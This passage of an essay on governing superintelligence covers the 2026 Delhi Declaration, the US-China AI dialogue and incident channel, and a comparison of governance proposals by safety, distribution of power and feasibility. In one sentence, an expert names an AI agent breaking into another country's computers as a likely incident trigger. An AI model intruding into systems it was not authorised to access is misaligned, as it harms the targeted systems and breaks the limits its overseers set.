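No international agreement yet determines who may build superintelligence. The broadest statement on AI is the Delhi Declaration of February 2026, which 88 countries signed, including the United States and China. Expreso's *El mundo se da la mano para establecer límites* (2026) reports that the summit behind the declaration was extended by a day because delegates could not agree on the text. The United States, which had rejected any form of global governance, joined once the text made clear that the guidelines were voluntary and non-binding.

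The Declaration calls for transparency, human supervision of critical decisions, and fairer access to chips for poorer countries. It also creates a "Trusted AI Commons", where countries can share methods for finding faults before they become dangerous. Expreso presents the Declaration as an attempt to set limits before superintelligence arrives. The provisions Expreso describes would affect how countries use AI and share its benefits much more than who develops the most powerful systems.

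The United States and China went a little further with each other after Trump and Xi met in Washington in September, when both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue and expected the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council called them an AI dialogue and expected the exchange "in November". "Super intelligence" here is just Trump's preferred term for AI.

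The two delegations held a first round in September under Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng and confirmed a second for 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026). It is unclear whether the second took place. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and, by Bessent's account, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Xi did publicly call for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety and keep AI under human control (Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026)).

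The incident channel could be useful even if the countries remain rivals, but it needs rules. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and that the two governments would then have to agree when to notify each other. He thinks an AI agent breaking into the other country's computers would be a likely trigger. Officials would also have to protect sensitive information, since a full report of an accident might reveal how the model worked.

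### Safety, power and feasibility

An exclusive joint project would probably be the safest arrangement if states could create it, because without close rivals its researchers could wait until they were ready. If one country kept a lead, it would have the same benefit for a shorter time, but safety would depend on one government's judgement. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) could prevent a reckless project but might start a war. Widely owned companies would still compete with one another unless governments limited them.

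Ranking the proposals by how widely they distribute power gives a different order. If one country succeeded in taking the lead, that country, or a small group of its officials, would be in the strongest position. MAIM preserves a balance between the great powers but gives most of the world no say. In a consortium like Intelsat, smaller members would have votes weighted by investment. Open investment could spread the profits very widely, especially if governments bought shares for people without savings, but votes and control might stay with a few founders and their government.

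The proposals that require the least from rivals are the easiest to carry out. The United States is already trying to keep a lead, and companies already sell shares. A joint project with China looks unlikely. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", and a shared laboratory would need far more trust than a treaty. Chinese experts at a forum in Hong Kong rejected American calls for a slowdown but favoured working with the United States on safety, according to DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı*. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, compared AI to civil aviation, where safety standards and compulsory incident reports coexist with rapid innovation.

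Inspecting AI systems jointly is therefore a more realistic starting point than building them jointly. Bessent expects the dialogue to include sharing good practice for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an essay for the Chinese magazine Caixin, proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. Both governments could adopt similar tests without sharing any models. But tests before release would miss systems that companies use only internally, so the two countries would eventually have to let inspectors see those too.
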